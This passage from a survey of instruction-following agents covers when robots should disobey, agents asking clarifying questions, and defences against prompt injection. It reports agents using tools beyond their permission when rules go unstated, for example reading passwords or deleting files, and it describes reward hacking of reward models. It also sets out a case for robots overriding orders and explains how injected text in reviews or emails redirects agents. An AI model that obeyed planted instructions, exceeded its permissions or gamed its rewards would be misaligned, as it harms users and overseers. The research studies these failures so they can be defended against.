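The best values of λ were close to 1, so the agent relied almost entirely on the speaker. The full system reached the goal in 53.5% of attempts in unfamiliar buildings, 30 percentage points more than earlier systems. Some of the improvement came not from reasoning about the speaker but from extra training instructions that the speaker network wrote, and from letting the agent see all around it and move directly to a neighbouring point. To compare 40 routes in advance, the agent had to look ahead through the building's photographs, which a robot in an unfamiliar building could not do.

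The speaker models treat what a person leaves out as evidence of what they want, but inverse reward design doesn't. A speaker who wanted the agent to reach the sofa had good reason to mention it, so not mentioning it is evidence that the sofa isn't the goal. Alice didn't mention lava because she hadn't thought of it, so her silence doesn't mean that the robot may cross it. An agent that receives an incomplete instruction has to judge whether the person would have mentioned the missing detail if it mattered.

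### When should an agent disobey?

An agent that infers what people want may conclude that they have given it the wrong order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied this with a robot that receives a series of orders from one person. The person usually gives good orders, and worse mistakes are less likely. The robot estimates the person's preferences from all the orders so far, then does whatever seems best by that estimate, even if that differs from the latest order.

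They measured the difference as the autonomy advantage:

Δ = expected reward from the robot's choice − expected reward from obeying

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot with a correct model of the person does at least as well, on average, as a robot that always obeys. Blind obedience is the best policy only if the person never makes mistakes. The more mistakes people make, the more they eventually gain from a robot that sometimes disobeys, but the longer the robot takes to learn what they want.

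This depends heavily on the model being correct. Suppose someone orders tea on 99 mornings and coffee on the hundredth. A robot whose model covers only that person's taste in drinks would treat the coffee order as a mistake and bring tea. If the coffee was for a guest, the robot is wrong, and it can't work this out by reasoning because its model doesn't include guests.

In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot with such a gap in its model could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Irrelevant extra factors did much less harm, since they made the robot more obedient and it still did better than one that always obeyed. The researchers also found that the robot could detect a gap by obeying the first ten orders and checking whether its model could explain each one as a sensible choice. If it often can't, the robot keeps obeying. They concluded that robots should eventually decide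 for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

In *Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Wang and Wu (2022) built agents that follow even bad orders. In their simplified strategy game, a player gathers resources, builds an army and fights a scripted opponent. They had recordings of people playing in pairs, with one giving commands such as "attack" or "retreat" and the other carrying them out. The pairs won fewer than half of their games, so an agent that only copied them would learn to follow commands but not to play well.

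The researchers alternated between reinforcement learning, in which the agent played without commands and learned to win, and imitation learning from both the human recordings and the agent's own winning games. The table compares this agent's win rates with those of an agent that learned from the recordings and then trained only to win.

| Source of commands | Agent trained to obey and win | Agent trained to win |
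|---|---|---|
| Script that gives good commands | 92.6% | 89.3% |
| No commands | 57.8% | 57.5% |
| Random | 29.8% | 53.3% |
| Model of human commanders | 11.0% | 43.6% |
| Script that gives the worst commands | 0.9% | 15.9% |

A low win rate in the lower rows is a sign of obedience. The obedient agent is clearly worse at winning under poor commands, as Milli and colleagues' theory predicts. Xu and colleagues accepted this because they wanted the human player to stay in charge, and they thought strict obedience acceptable in a video game. Thirty students who played with the agents noticed less difference than the table suggests. On average, they ranked the obedient agent 2.3 out of four for following commands and the agent trained only to win 2.8.

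Neither approach solves the problem of an incomplete instruction, because an agent can't obey the part that the user left out. The robot with the tea would have done better to ask the user.

### Asking within a budget

*Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (2018) describes an agent that can ask for help while it looks for an object inside a building. The agent has a camera but no map, and it doesn't know where it is. It learns to recognise when it needs help and signals an advisor, who replies with a short instruction describing an intermediate goal. In Room-to-Room, by contrast, the person has to provide all the directions before the agent sets off.

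More help makes success more likely, so an agent trained only to succeed would constantly ask for it. The researchers therefore trained the agent to succeed as often as possible within a fixed limit on requests. Users set the limit according to how much interruption they will accept. This is easier than choosing how many points to deduct for each request, which a designer would have to do if a single reward combined success and requests.

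The advisor in this arrangement always has useful information and understands what the agent needs, and the agent never has to put its problem into words. Asking a person about an incomplete request is harder because the agent has to notice that something is missing, work out what to ask, and use the reply.

### Do software agents notice what is missing?

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested these three abilities separately. They had GPT-4o rewrite 500 real issues from Python projects, mostly bug reports, as shorter versions with much of the detail removed. A second copy of GPT-4o played the user and answered only from the original issue, or replied that it didn't have the information. Unlike the replayed setters in the Playhouse, this user could respond to whatever the agent asked.

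When the researchers required the agents to ask, all six models did significantly better on the shortened issues than without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full issues, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-v2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B. The answers helped, but no model did as well as it had on the full issues.

The models rarely asked questions unless the prompt encouraged them to. In another experiment, each agent received either a full or a shortened issue and could decide whether to ask questions. A neutral prompt allowed questions if anything was unclear, and a stronger one described asking as critical to success.

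| Model | Asked about a full issue: neutral prompt | Failed to ask about a shortened one: neutral prompt | Asked about a full issue: strong prompt | Failed to ask about a shortened one: strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
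| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A good agent would have low numbers in every column. With the strong prompt, only Claude Sonnet 4 came close. Llama asked about nearly everything, whether or not it needed to, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. The shortened issues looked obviously different from the full ones, so most of these models should have found them easy to tell apart. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, and the difference between Sonnet 4 and the others suggests that this ability was already improving.

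Models that were good at programming didn't always use the answers to their questions well. Qwen 3 Coder was about as good as Sonnet 4 at fixing ordinary issues, but after asking which files to change, it often searched the project and found the same files again. The Sonnet models usually looked through the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there, such as how the program should behave. DeepSeek asked about implementation details that a user was unlikely to know.

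### Training a model to ask useful questions

In April 2026, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig followed this up by training a small model, CLARITI, to ask the questions on behalf of a separate coding agent. They first removed different kinds of information from issues to see which mattered most. The agent's success rate was 23.7% on 700 incomplete issues, compared with 43.8% on the full versions. Details of the error, such as the message the program printed when it crashed, seemed to matter most, but the estimates were too uncertain to rank the kinds of information firmly.

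They then compared questions that could be answered from the original issue with questions that couldn't. Most users can respond to "Share the stack trace" (the program's record of where it crashed). But the person reporting the bug probably doesn't know the answer to "What is the middleware execution order?", which is about the software's internals.

CLARITI's reward is the average of four scores, each between 0 and 1. They measure whether the questions avoid repeating what the issue already contains, differ from one another and from stock questions, are ones the user can answer, and concern the kinds of information that matter most. The model has to reach a minimum on one score before the next one counts. This order guards against reward hacking. For example, if an issue already includes exit code 1, asking for the exit code would score well for being answerable, but the agent would learn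 nothing.

The researchers tested the questions on 250 incomplete issues. Another model answered from the original text before the coding agent started work.

| Source of questions | Issues resolved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI, trained without the score for questions users can answer | 24.4% | 2.5 |
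| Full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI resolved only three more issues than GPT-5, so its advantage is that it asked 41% fewer questions. When it was trained without the score for questions that users can answer, nearly all of the benefit of asking questions disappeared. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions actively harm the agent by filling its context with useless text. Their figures don't establish this, because the model trained without that score still did slightly better than asking nothing, and its questions were answerable about as often as those of GPT-5 nano, which helped much more. Even with the full reward, the original issue contained answers to only 37% of CLARITI's questions, though a real user might know things that the issue left out.

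In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (September 2026), Li, Wu and Meng trained models with separate rewards for deciding when to ask and for asking something useful. Their models answer questions about tables and texts and don't use tools. In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for more context, learned nothing new from the reply, and gave the wrong number. The trained model asked which period the user meant and got the answer right.

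To reward a useful question, the researchers measure how much the user's reply u raises the probability of the correct answer y:

gain = log P(y | conversation with u) − log P(y | conversation without u)

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. If the reply only restates the question, the probability doesn't change, so the gain is zero. The model also gets a separate reward of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question, and loses 0.3 if it fails to ask about one or asks about a clear question.

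A frozen copy of the model calculates the gain. When the researchers let the policy calculate its own gain as it trained, its overall score for correct answers fell from 0.795 to 0.607 out of 1. This result is compatible with Leike and colleagues' advice to keep updating a reward model, because they wanted people to correct the reward model as the agent changed, whereas here the policy graded itself.

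Both rewards were necessary. Without the reward for deciding when to ask, the model asked about only 17% of ambiguous questions, compared with 87% with both. Without the gain reward, it still asked about 76%, but then answered less accurately. The method also needs someone to label which training questions are ambiguous. This is much harder for a long software task, where the agent may not notice that something is missing until halfway through.

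### Rules that the user leaves out

A missing goal is fairly easy to notice because the agent can't get far without one. But if the user forgets to mention a restriction, the agent can finish the job and never find out. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compared these cases using 48 tasks. Each task had one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context (details such as which file or data source to use) or the rules were either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version with four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and tools, for a total of 20,160 runs.

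The agents received no replies to their questions during these runs. To estimate how much replies would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which the agent asked a question and replaced its result with the same system's average result on the complete task.

| What was wrong with the instruction | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both | Did both, if questions were answered (estimate) |
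|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the instructions left out the rules, agents finished slightly more tasks than with complete instructions, but they broke a rule in every task they finished. In one task, an agent has to set the permissions on some directories. It fails if it opens a protected profile or a source of passwords, even if it sets the permissions correctly.

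The zero is weak evidence that agents ignore limits. Huang and colleagues judged the agents by rules that the agents could no longer see, and supplied tools whose use would break those rules. In a scheduling task, for example, one ambiguous version prohibited "clearly secret" material but described the tools for reading profiles as resources for the job, so an agent had some reason to think it was allowed to use them. The evidence is weaker still because the agents kept to the rules in nearly 99% of runs with complete instructions.

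It is better evidence that agents assume an action is allowed when the instruction doesn't mention it. They rarely asked when the rules were unclear, so the estimated benefit of answering their questions is small in the last two rows. When the goal was missing, by contrast, answers might have nearly tripled the success rate. A protected file that the instruction doesn't mention poses the same problem as the lava. Alice's robot avoided the lava by assuming the worst about anything its designer had not tested, but a software agent that did this would refuse to open most files. Some actions, such as reading passwords or deleting data, are risky enough that the agent should check first even if the instruction doesn't forbid them.

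Huang and colleagues also describe UnderSpecBench, a 2026 benchmark of instructions for deploying and running software. It varies how clear the user's intention is, how certain the target is and how far the agent's permission extends, then checks whether the agent acts on the wrong target or exceeds its permission. For instance, an agent might correctly understand that a user wants to free up disk space, but delete files it had no permission to delete. The success detector would miss this if it checked only the free space.

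### The cost of asking too much

An agent that asked about everything would rarely exceed its permission, but few people would want to use it. Every question takes up the user's time, and the work may have to stop until the user replies. Asking doesn't necessarily reduce the number of steps the agent takes, either. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 solved more issues when it could ask questions, but it took an average of 75 steps, compared with 65 when it couldn't.

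Asking more questions also doesn't keep improving the result. Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) found that as the number of questions increased, success levelled off and the share that the user could answer fell. Li and colleagues found that an untrained model scored 0.312 on questions about financial tables when it answered directly, but only 0.177 when it first had to ask a fixed, general question, which added a step without resolving anything.

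Even a selective model can ask more unnecessary questions than useful ones if most requests are clear. In the same test, only 16% of the questions were ambiguous. The trained model asked for clarification on 87% of these and 26% of the clear ones. For every hundred questions, it would therefore ask about 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones, so roughly three in five of its requests for clarification were unnecessary. On two sets of general-knowledge questions, it asked much less often, about 6% and 9% of the time.

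The number of questions is also an imperfect measure of the burden on users. In one example, GPT-5 nano asked in a single question for the whole process of building a document, including the exact commands and any custom scripts. For the same issue, CLARITI asked three questions, requesting screenshots, a short example and version numbers. Someone reporting a bug would probably find CLARITI's three easier to answer. Rewarding agents for asking fewer questions may lead them to ask longer ones.

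### Which early remedy came back?

Researchers have adopted asking questions more widely than any other early remedy, but they seem to have drawn the idea from other research. Li and colleagues built on earlier work on search engines and question answering, and Huang and colleagues took their categories partly from the study of software requirements. Neither paper cites the navigation agent that asked for help or inverse reward design.

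The navigation agent let users set a limit on its requests, a useful feature that both of the new training methods lack. CLARITI's reward depends on the quality of its questions and not directly on their number, while Li and colleagues use the same fixed penalty for every unnecessary request. A user who wants no questions and one who would happily answer ten therefore get the same behaviour, unless the developer retrains the model or the user can change it with a prompt. *Ambig-SWE* shows that prompts are unreliable for this, since stronger encouragement to ask questions made Claude Haiku 3.5 ask more and DeepSeek-v2 ask less.

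The new methods also don't use the central idea of inverse reward design, that an agent should be most careful in situations the designer had no reason to consider. CLARITI learns to ask for information that will help the coding agent finish its task. In *AM-Bench*, the agents with missing rules could finish their tasks without those rules, so rewarding questions that help an agent finish would give them no reason to ask.

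## Keeping the user's instruction apart from other text

An agent that knows exactly what its user wants can still go wrong by acting on someone else's request. Language model agents read emails, web pages and product reviews written by strangers, and any of these can contain a sentence worded as an order. Most agents from 2016 to 2020 were safe from this mistake because they received instructions through a separate input.

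### A network for the words alone

In *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding*, Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues (2017) built an agent that follows instructions such as "Go to the green torch" in a world adapted from the shooting game *Doom*. Each episode has five objects, and only one is correct. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and it has 30 steps to reach the correct object.

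The view and the instruction go into different networks. The image network produces a set of feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing where in the view some feature appears, such as a colour or a shape. The language network turns the instruction into a gate for each map, a number between 0 and 1. The agent then multiplies every value in a map by that map's gate:

gated map k = gₖ × feature map k

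As a simplified example, suppose there are four maps, for green, red, pillars and torches. The instruction "Go to the green pillar" sets the gates for green and pillars to 0.9 and the other two to 0.1. A green pillar then scores 0.9 on two maps, for a total of 1.8. A red pillar or a green torch scores 0.9 on one map and 0.1 on another, for a total of 1.0. The policy receives only the gated maps, so the green pillar stands out. With "Go to the red torch", the same green pillar would score 0.2.

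The AGILE agent of Bahdanau and colleagues also had a separate input for the instruction. In one version, a language network processed the instruction, and its output scaled and shifted the features in every layer of the image network. In the standard version, the program assembled the network from small modules, one for each word of the instruction, so the instruction determined the network's structure.

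In these agents, the instruction controlled how the network processed the image. A sign on the wall with the words "go to the red torch" would have been just another pattern of pixels. Training did not reward the image network for learning to read, and the language network never received any part of the image.

In 2018, Leike and colleagues cited AGILE when they suggested that reward models should take instructions in ordinary language as an input. They said such instructions form a "separate privileged channel", which should be easier to protect and harder to spoof than instructions that arrive through observation. They made the point in one sentence and did not test it.

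### One sequence for everything

A language model agent has no such channel. The software around the model assembles one long text from the general rules of the company that made the model, instructions from the application's developer, the user's request, and the result of every tool call so far. Markers show where each part begins and what kind of source it came from. The model processes all of it with the same network and predicts what comes next.

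*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that developers combine instructions and data in this way deliberately. This lets an agent read a page about installing a program and then install it. But the model has also learned to carry out requests, and a marker showing that text came from a web page is only one clue about whether to carry out a request in it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare hotels, and one of the reviews contains a sentence asking the agent to forward the user's booking details. That sentence is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent will read. The attacker may want the agent to do something the user never requested, or to change a detail of what the user did request, such as the recipient. Anthropic notes that every web page, embedded document and advertisement could carry such an attack.

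### Teaching a model whose instructions count

One remedy is to train the model to give some sources more authority than others. Wallace and colleagues proposed this "instruction hierarchy" in 2024, and *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that OpenAI now uses. OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally text from tools.

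The rule goes through the sources in that order, starting with the set of all possible responses. Each source's instructions narrow the set to the responses that satisfy them, unless that would leave none, in which case the rule ignores those instructions:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response is in both sets
Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Here Cᵢ is the set of responses that would satisfy source i, and Bᵢ is the set that remains after the agent considers that source. Suppose a user wants a summary of a web page, with the summary entirely in French, and the page contains an order to reply entirely in English. No response can satisfy both, so the agent ignores the page's order.

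Taken literally, this rule has a gap. If the page instead contains an order to email the summary to a stranger, nothing in the user's request forbids it, so under the rule the agent should both write the summary in French and send the email. The agents in *AM-Bench* made a similar mistake when they assumed that anything the instruction didn't mention was allowed. A model therefore has to learn to treat an unrelated request from a tool as a conflict. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), Wallace and colleagues trained models to ignore unrelated requests as well as opposing ones.

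Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini on tasks that would be easy if the instructions didn't conflict. For example, a high-priority message might require every response to include the word "kiwi". A second model then writes a low-priority message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break this rule, testing drafts on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revising them. GPT-5-Mini responds to the final draft several times, and a short program scores the responses. The program checks only the high-priority rule, so it works whatever the second model writes. Guo and colleagues used programs because a judging model would have been more vulnerable to reward hacking.

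GPT-5-Mini could also have earned reward by refusing anything that looked suspicious. To prevent this, the researchers included tasks that only appear to involve a forbidden request, such as asking for a password that is not confidential according to the high-priority message. When they left these tasks out, the model scored 0.61 instead of 0.77 for helpfulness on a safety test.

The training raised GPT-5-Mini's score on OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection from 0.44 to a perfect 1.00. On a public test, CyberSecEval 2, the score rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. The attacks in the internal test were fixed in advance, but Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the model on tasks like those in the training set. These people could revise their attacks after each failure. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. Having a second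 copy of the trained model check each response reduced the latter figure to 7.1%.

The 11.7% shows why a perfect score against fixed attacks is weak evidence of security. It isn't an estimate of how often prompt injection works, because these people were trying to make the model break simple rules, not planting text for an agent to find. The researchers also trained an attacking model against a frozen copy of the improved GPT-5-Mini, and the attacking model's success rate gradually rose. This resembles the Atari experiment, in which a policy learned to exploit a frozen reward model.

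Prompt injection succeeds much less often against newer models. In February 2026, Anthropic published results for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reported that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards, and that by the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. No attacks succeeded against a later model, Claude Opus 5, in any of the 129 scenarios of a browser test, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

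These tests differ too much to show how quickly models improved over the year, but other reports also suggest that models have become harder to fool. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's system card for those models, reports a further improvement with Fable 5.1. *RAISED* (2026) describes an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, that was rarely fooled on two common benchmarks even without added defences. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that its latest models had already reached the limit of commonly used tests, so the company trained a model to find harder attacks. Even a 2% success rate could make an attack worthwhile, since thousands of agents may read the same web page.

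### Keeping untrusted text away from the choice of action

Training makes attacks less likely to succeed but can't guarantee that they fail. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that developers should instead restrict what an agent can do after it has read untrusted text, so that the text can't trigger a harmful action even if it completely misleads the model.

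Their simplest example is a request to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". Before the agent reads anything, it commits to a plan of two steps: read today's calendar, then write an email to John Doe's address. Because the plan is fixed, an instruction that an attacker has put in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient. But the agent writes the email after it reads the calendar, so the attacker could still change what the email says.

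A stronger design uses two language models. The first receives the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. The second reads the untrusted text but can't use tools. In the calendar example, the first model has the second turn the calendar entries into a readable schedule. An ordinary program stores the result under a label, and the first model issues a command to email whatever is under that label to John Doe. The program inserts the text only when it sends the email. In a further version, the first model writes all of these steps as a short computer program before any of them run.

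The content of the email is still open to attack in both versions. Restricting the second model's output can reduce this risk. For example, if a user wants an agent to send this month's invoices to the accounts department, the system can give each file to a separate model that may answer only yes or no. At worst, a malicious file would then be wrongly counted as an invoice.

All these designs make the agent less flexible. An agent that answers questions from a database, for instance, can normally look at the results and decide whether it needs another search. If the planning model isn't allowed to see the results, it can't make that decision.

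The restriction is even more awkward for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they normally look at it before every action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a model write the entire plan without seeing the screen, with branches for what might be on it. While the plan runs, a second model answers questions such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the answer determines which branch the agent takes. The plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for an older benchmark in which agents use tools such as email directly. About half of each plan went unused.

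Agents with this design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test of computer use. Nothing on the screen can add a step to the plan, but a misleading page can still make the second model answer wrongly and the agent take the wrong branch of the plan.

### How much the early separation anticipated

Leike and colleagues named this problem in 2018, but nobody had measured it in an instruction-following agent or designed a remedy for it. The separate input for instructions seems to have been a by-product of working with images, which need a different kind of network from words. Chaplot and colleagues found that their gates worked better than joining the outputs of the two networks, but the instruction had its own network in both versions. They tested the agent with new arrangements of objects and with 15 instructions it had not seen in training, but they did not try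 to mislead it.

The separate input also gave less protection than the newer designs do. Nothing in the agent's view could replace the instruction, but the agent still chose each movement based on what it saw, so someone could have sent it to the wrong object by painting a red torch green. In the calendar example, by contrast, the plan is fixed before the agent reads anything.

Leike and colleagues also proposed dividing the policy into one part that writes a plan and another that carries it out, which is closer to these designs. However, their purpose was to let the user review the plan before it was carried out, and they did not suggest hiding observations from the part that writes it.

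Some current research tries to restore something like the separate input. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) lists "structured input channels" among the ways to mark a boundary between instructions and data. One such method, StruQ, divides the model's input into the user's request and external data, and trains the model to respond only to the request. Guo and colleagues mention another, which adds a learned signal to the model's internal representation of each piece of text to mark its type of source. In both methods, the same network still reads everything, so the model has to learn to respect a boundary that was built into the agent in *Doom*.

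Some early agents did observe text other than their instructions, and Luketina and colleagues describe several that learned from it. The program that read the manual for *Civilization II* learned which sentences were relevant to the current situation and which words described a situation or an action. It learned this without labelled examples, only by trying to predict how well different moves would turn out. In another game, short descriptions such as "an enemy who chases you" helped an agent predict how unfamiliar creatures would move. In text adventures such as *Zork*, all of the agent's observations and actions are language.

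These agents did better by using what they read, even when it was worded as an order. For example, an agent could safely follow the advice to jump over rolling skulls because its reward came from the game, not the text. If the advice had been wrong during training, following it would have lowered the agent's score, and the agent could have learned to ignore the advice. This would not have protected it from false advice that appeared only after training.

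Luketina and colleagues wanted researchers to make much more use of ordinary text from the web, including how-to guides and game walkthroughs. They identified two difficulties, which were finding the useful information and connecting it to what the agent observes. They did not list deciding whether to trust the text's author as a difficulty. Early research had therefore produced agents with a protected instruction and agents that learned from other people's text, but it had not studied the conflict between protecting the instruction and learning from other text.

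### When the user wants the agent to follow a document

This conflict arises whenever a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email, or to set up a program by following its installation guide. The user has given the document some authority, but the planning model can't include its steps in the plan without reading them. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that strict isolation has fundamental limits when untrusted data specifies the necessary actions.

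Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of this in *AgentDyn*. They wrote 60 tasks involving shopping, software projects and everyday errands. Each requires the agent to change its plan partway through and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a message on a checkout page asking the customer to log in. The researchers then added attacks. All rows of the table except the last are for GPT-4o.

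| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| Filter that looks for injected instructions (PIGuard) | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Choosing the permitted tools in advance (Tool Filter) | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Fixed program written in advance (CaMeL) | 0% | 0% |
| Initial plan, with checks on later changes (DRIFT) | 30.0% | 0.8% |
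| Model trained to ignore instructions in data (Meta SecAlign) | 55.0% | 9.0% |

CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a program and strictly controls where data can go, stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks. Li and colleagues chose only tasks that a fixed plan can't handle, so this result doesn't mean CaMeL would fail on other tasks. They report that on AgentDojo, an older benchmark, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks and remained useful. But only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. How much usefulness an agent loses in practice by following a fixed plan depends on how often users set each kind of task, which neither benchmark measures.

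Meta SecAlign had the best balance, which suggests that training can teach a model to tell helpful instructions from harmful ones. But it was only slightly more secure than Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was built from. Attacks on Llama succeeded 11.9% of the time. Llama also completed only 10% of the tasks, so some attacks may have failed because it was not good at using tools.

Li and colleagues had also told every agent to finish its task without asking the user for confirmation, because agents otherwise tended to stop and ask when something unexpected came up. This let them compare the defences, but it removed a safeguard that many users would want. Even with that safeguard, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn, tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions.

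*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed tests often overstate how well defences work, and that attacks succeed most when the user leaves the choice of action to a document. In such cases, the model can't reject an instruction just because it came from the document. It has to judge whether the user would have wanted that instruction followed, which is the same kind of inference as working out what an incomplete request means.

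The source of an instruction can help with this judgment. Li and colleagues point out that a message in a shop's official checkout form is usually more trustworthy than the same words in a customer review. A developer can also limit how much authority a document has. Someone who asks an agent to pay the bills in an email presumably wants the email to determine the amounts, but may be happy to restrict payments to companies they have paid before. A program can enforce that restriction without understanding the email. Such limits are harder to set for a request like "do whatever this email asks", because the user may not know in advance which actions will be needed.

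## Why some lessons carried over and others were lost

Jan Leike was probably the person best placed to carry the lessons of instruction-following agents over to language models. Leike co-wrote the AGILE paper in 2018 and was first author of the agenda on reward models that appeared later that year. By 2022, Leike was one of two team leads on OpenAI's InstructGPT project. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the project used human feedback to make OpenAI's language model GPT-3 follow written requests.

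### People who worked on both

Ouyang and colleagues took their aim, a model that acts in accordance with the user's intention, directly from the 2018 agenda. They also used its separation of reward model and policy. But they traced the method from experiments with simulated robots and Atari games to work on summarising text. They cited AGILE once, alongside the 2020 Playroom paper, in a sentence about "instruction following for navigation". AGILE's agent arranges blocks, so the description is odd, and it suggests that they saw this research as a related but separate subject.

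Leike's career helps to explain how reward modelling reached language models, but the same chain of citations could exist even if nobody had written AGILE. In their reward modelling agenda, Leike and colleagues deliberately set aside the question of when an agent should disobey, which Milli and colleagues had studied a year earlier. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that their models usually followed a user's instruction even if the result could be harmful, and called this perhaps the models' greatest limitation. They may have inherited this omission from the agenda, though neither paper shows that they did.

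Other researchers also moved from instruction-following agents to language model agents. Daniel Fried had built agents that reason about why a speaker chose certain words, and Yonatan Bisk had helped show that navigation agents could often manage without their directions. Both co-wrote WebArena (2023), a benchmark that tests language model agents on realistic websites, with Graham Neubig. Neubig later co-wrote both studies by Vijayvargiya and colleagues on asking users for missing information. Neither study cites Fried's or Bisk's work on instructions.

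Karthik Narasimhan trained an agent to play text-based games in 2015 and co-wrote OpenAI's first GPT paper in 2018. Narasimhan later helped create ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting, and the benchmarks SWE-bench and τ-bench.

At least one later paper combined two of the early ideas. In 2022 Fried and Dan Klein, who had worked together on the speaker models, joined Jessy Lin and Anca Dragan, a co-author of *Inverse Reward Design*, to publish a paper on inferring rewards from language. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) cites that paper and the survey by Luketina and colleagues. So some of this research reached people who were training language models, although a citation doesn't show that it changed what they did.

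Careers alone can't explain why some lessons survived and others disappeared, because people with the right experience were in a position to pass on both kinds.

### When following an instruction meant writing a reply

A better explanation is that the task changed. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) argued in *Alignment of Language Agents* that researchers had mostly thought about "delegate agents", which act on a person's behalf, often in the physical world. Their paper focused instead on "language agents", which can only produce text, whereas today's language model agents also use tools. Language models were improving quickly, and companies can release software faster than robots. A text-only system also seemed easier to control and might be able to explain itself in words.

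"Alignment of Language Agents" discussed four kinds of bad behaviour: deception, manipulation, harmful content and gaming. According to the paper, there was plenty of evidence of gaming by delegate agents, but examples from language agents were only beginning to appear. In one, a system learned to write summaries that its reward model scored highly but people disliked. In another, two negotiating agents were rewarded for successful deals but not for intelligible English, and they developed a language that people couldn't understand.

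The agents of 2016 to 2020 fit this division awkwardly. They received language and produced movements, so they counted as delegates under the definition, however well they understood instructions. But an agent that played a text-based game by typing commands counted as a language agent.

As InstructGPT shows, following an instruction came to mean writing one reply to a prompt, such as a customer's request for a story about a bear who befriends a seal. A reward model scores the reply, and the episode ends. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a bandit problem because each episode has only one decision.

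Several of the old problems almost disappear in this setting. The agent's only action is writing a reply, which is also the result, so a person who reads it has seen everything the agent did. The reply changes nothing else until somebody uses it. The model can write text that the reward model scores too highly, but it can't edit the reward model's code.

The model also had little opportunity to learn to ask questions. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to infer what each user wanted and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. They recognised that a labeller's guess might differ from what the user meant, but the model had no way to find out during training, because a question would have ended the episode before anyone could answer it. The agents in the Playhouse had a similar difficulty with recorded setters.

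The separate input for instructions also disappeared. In one example, the prompt contains both a summary of a Broadway play and a request for the outline of a commercial. The user supplied both, so the model had little need to tell them apart. Confusing them becomes dangerous only when some of the text comes from a stranger.

### Gaming stayed in view

Reward gaming survived the change because a policy can exploit a reward model with a single reply. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward to discourage this:

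R = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here r is the reward model's score for reply y to prompt x, π is the policy, and π₀ is the model after imitation but before reinforcement learning. The constant β sets the size of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and training has made a reply 100 times as likely as before, the penalty is 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46. The change is worthwhile only if the reward model scores the reply highly enough to offset this penalty. The Playhouse agent had instead stayed close to familiar behaviour by continuing to imitate people during reinforcement learning.

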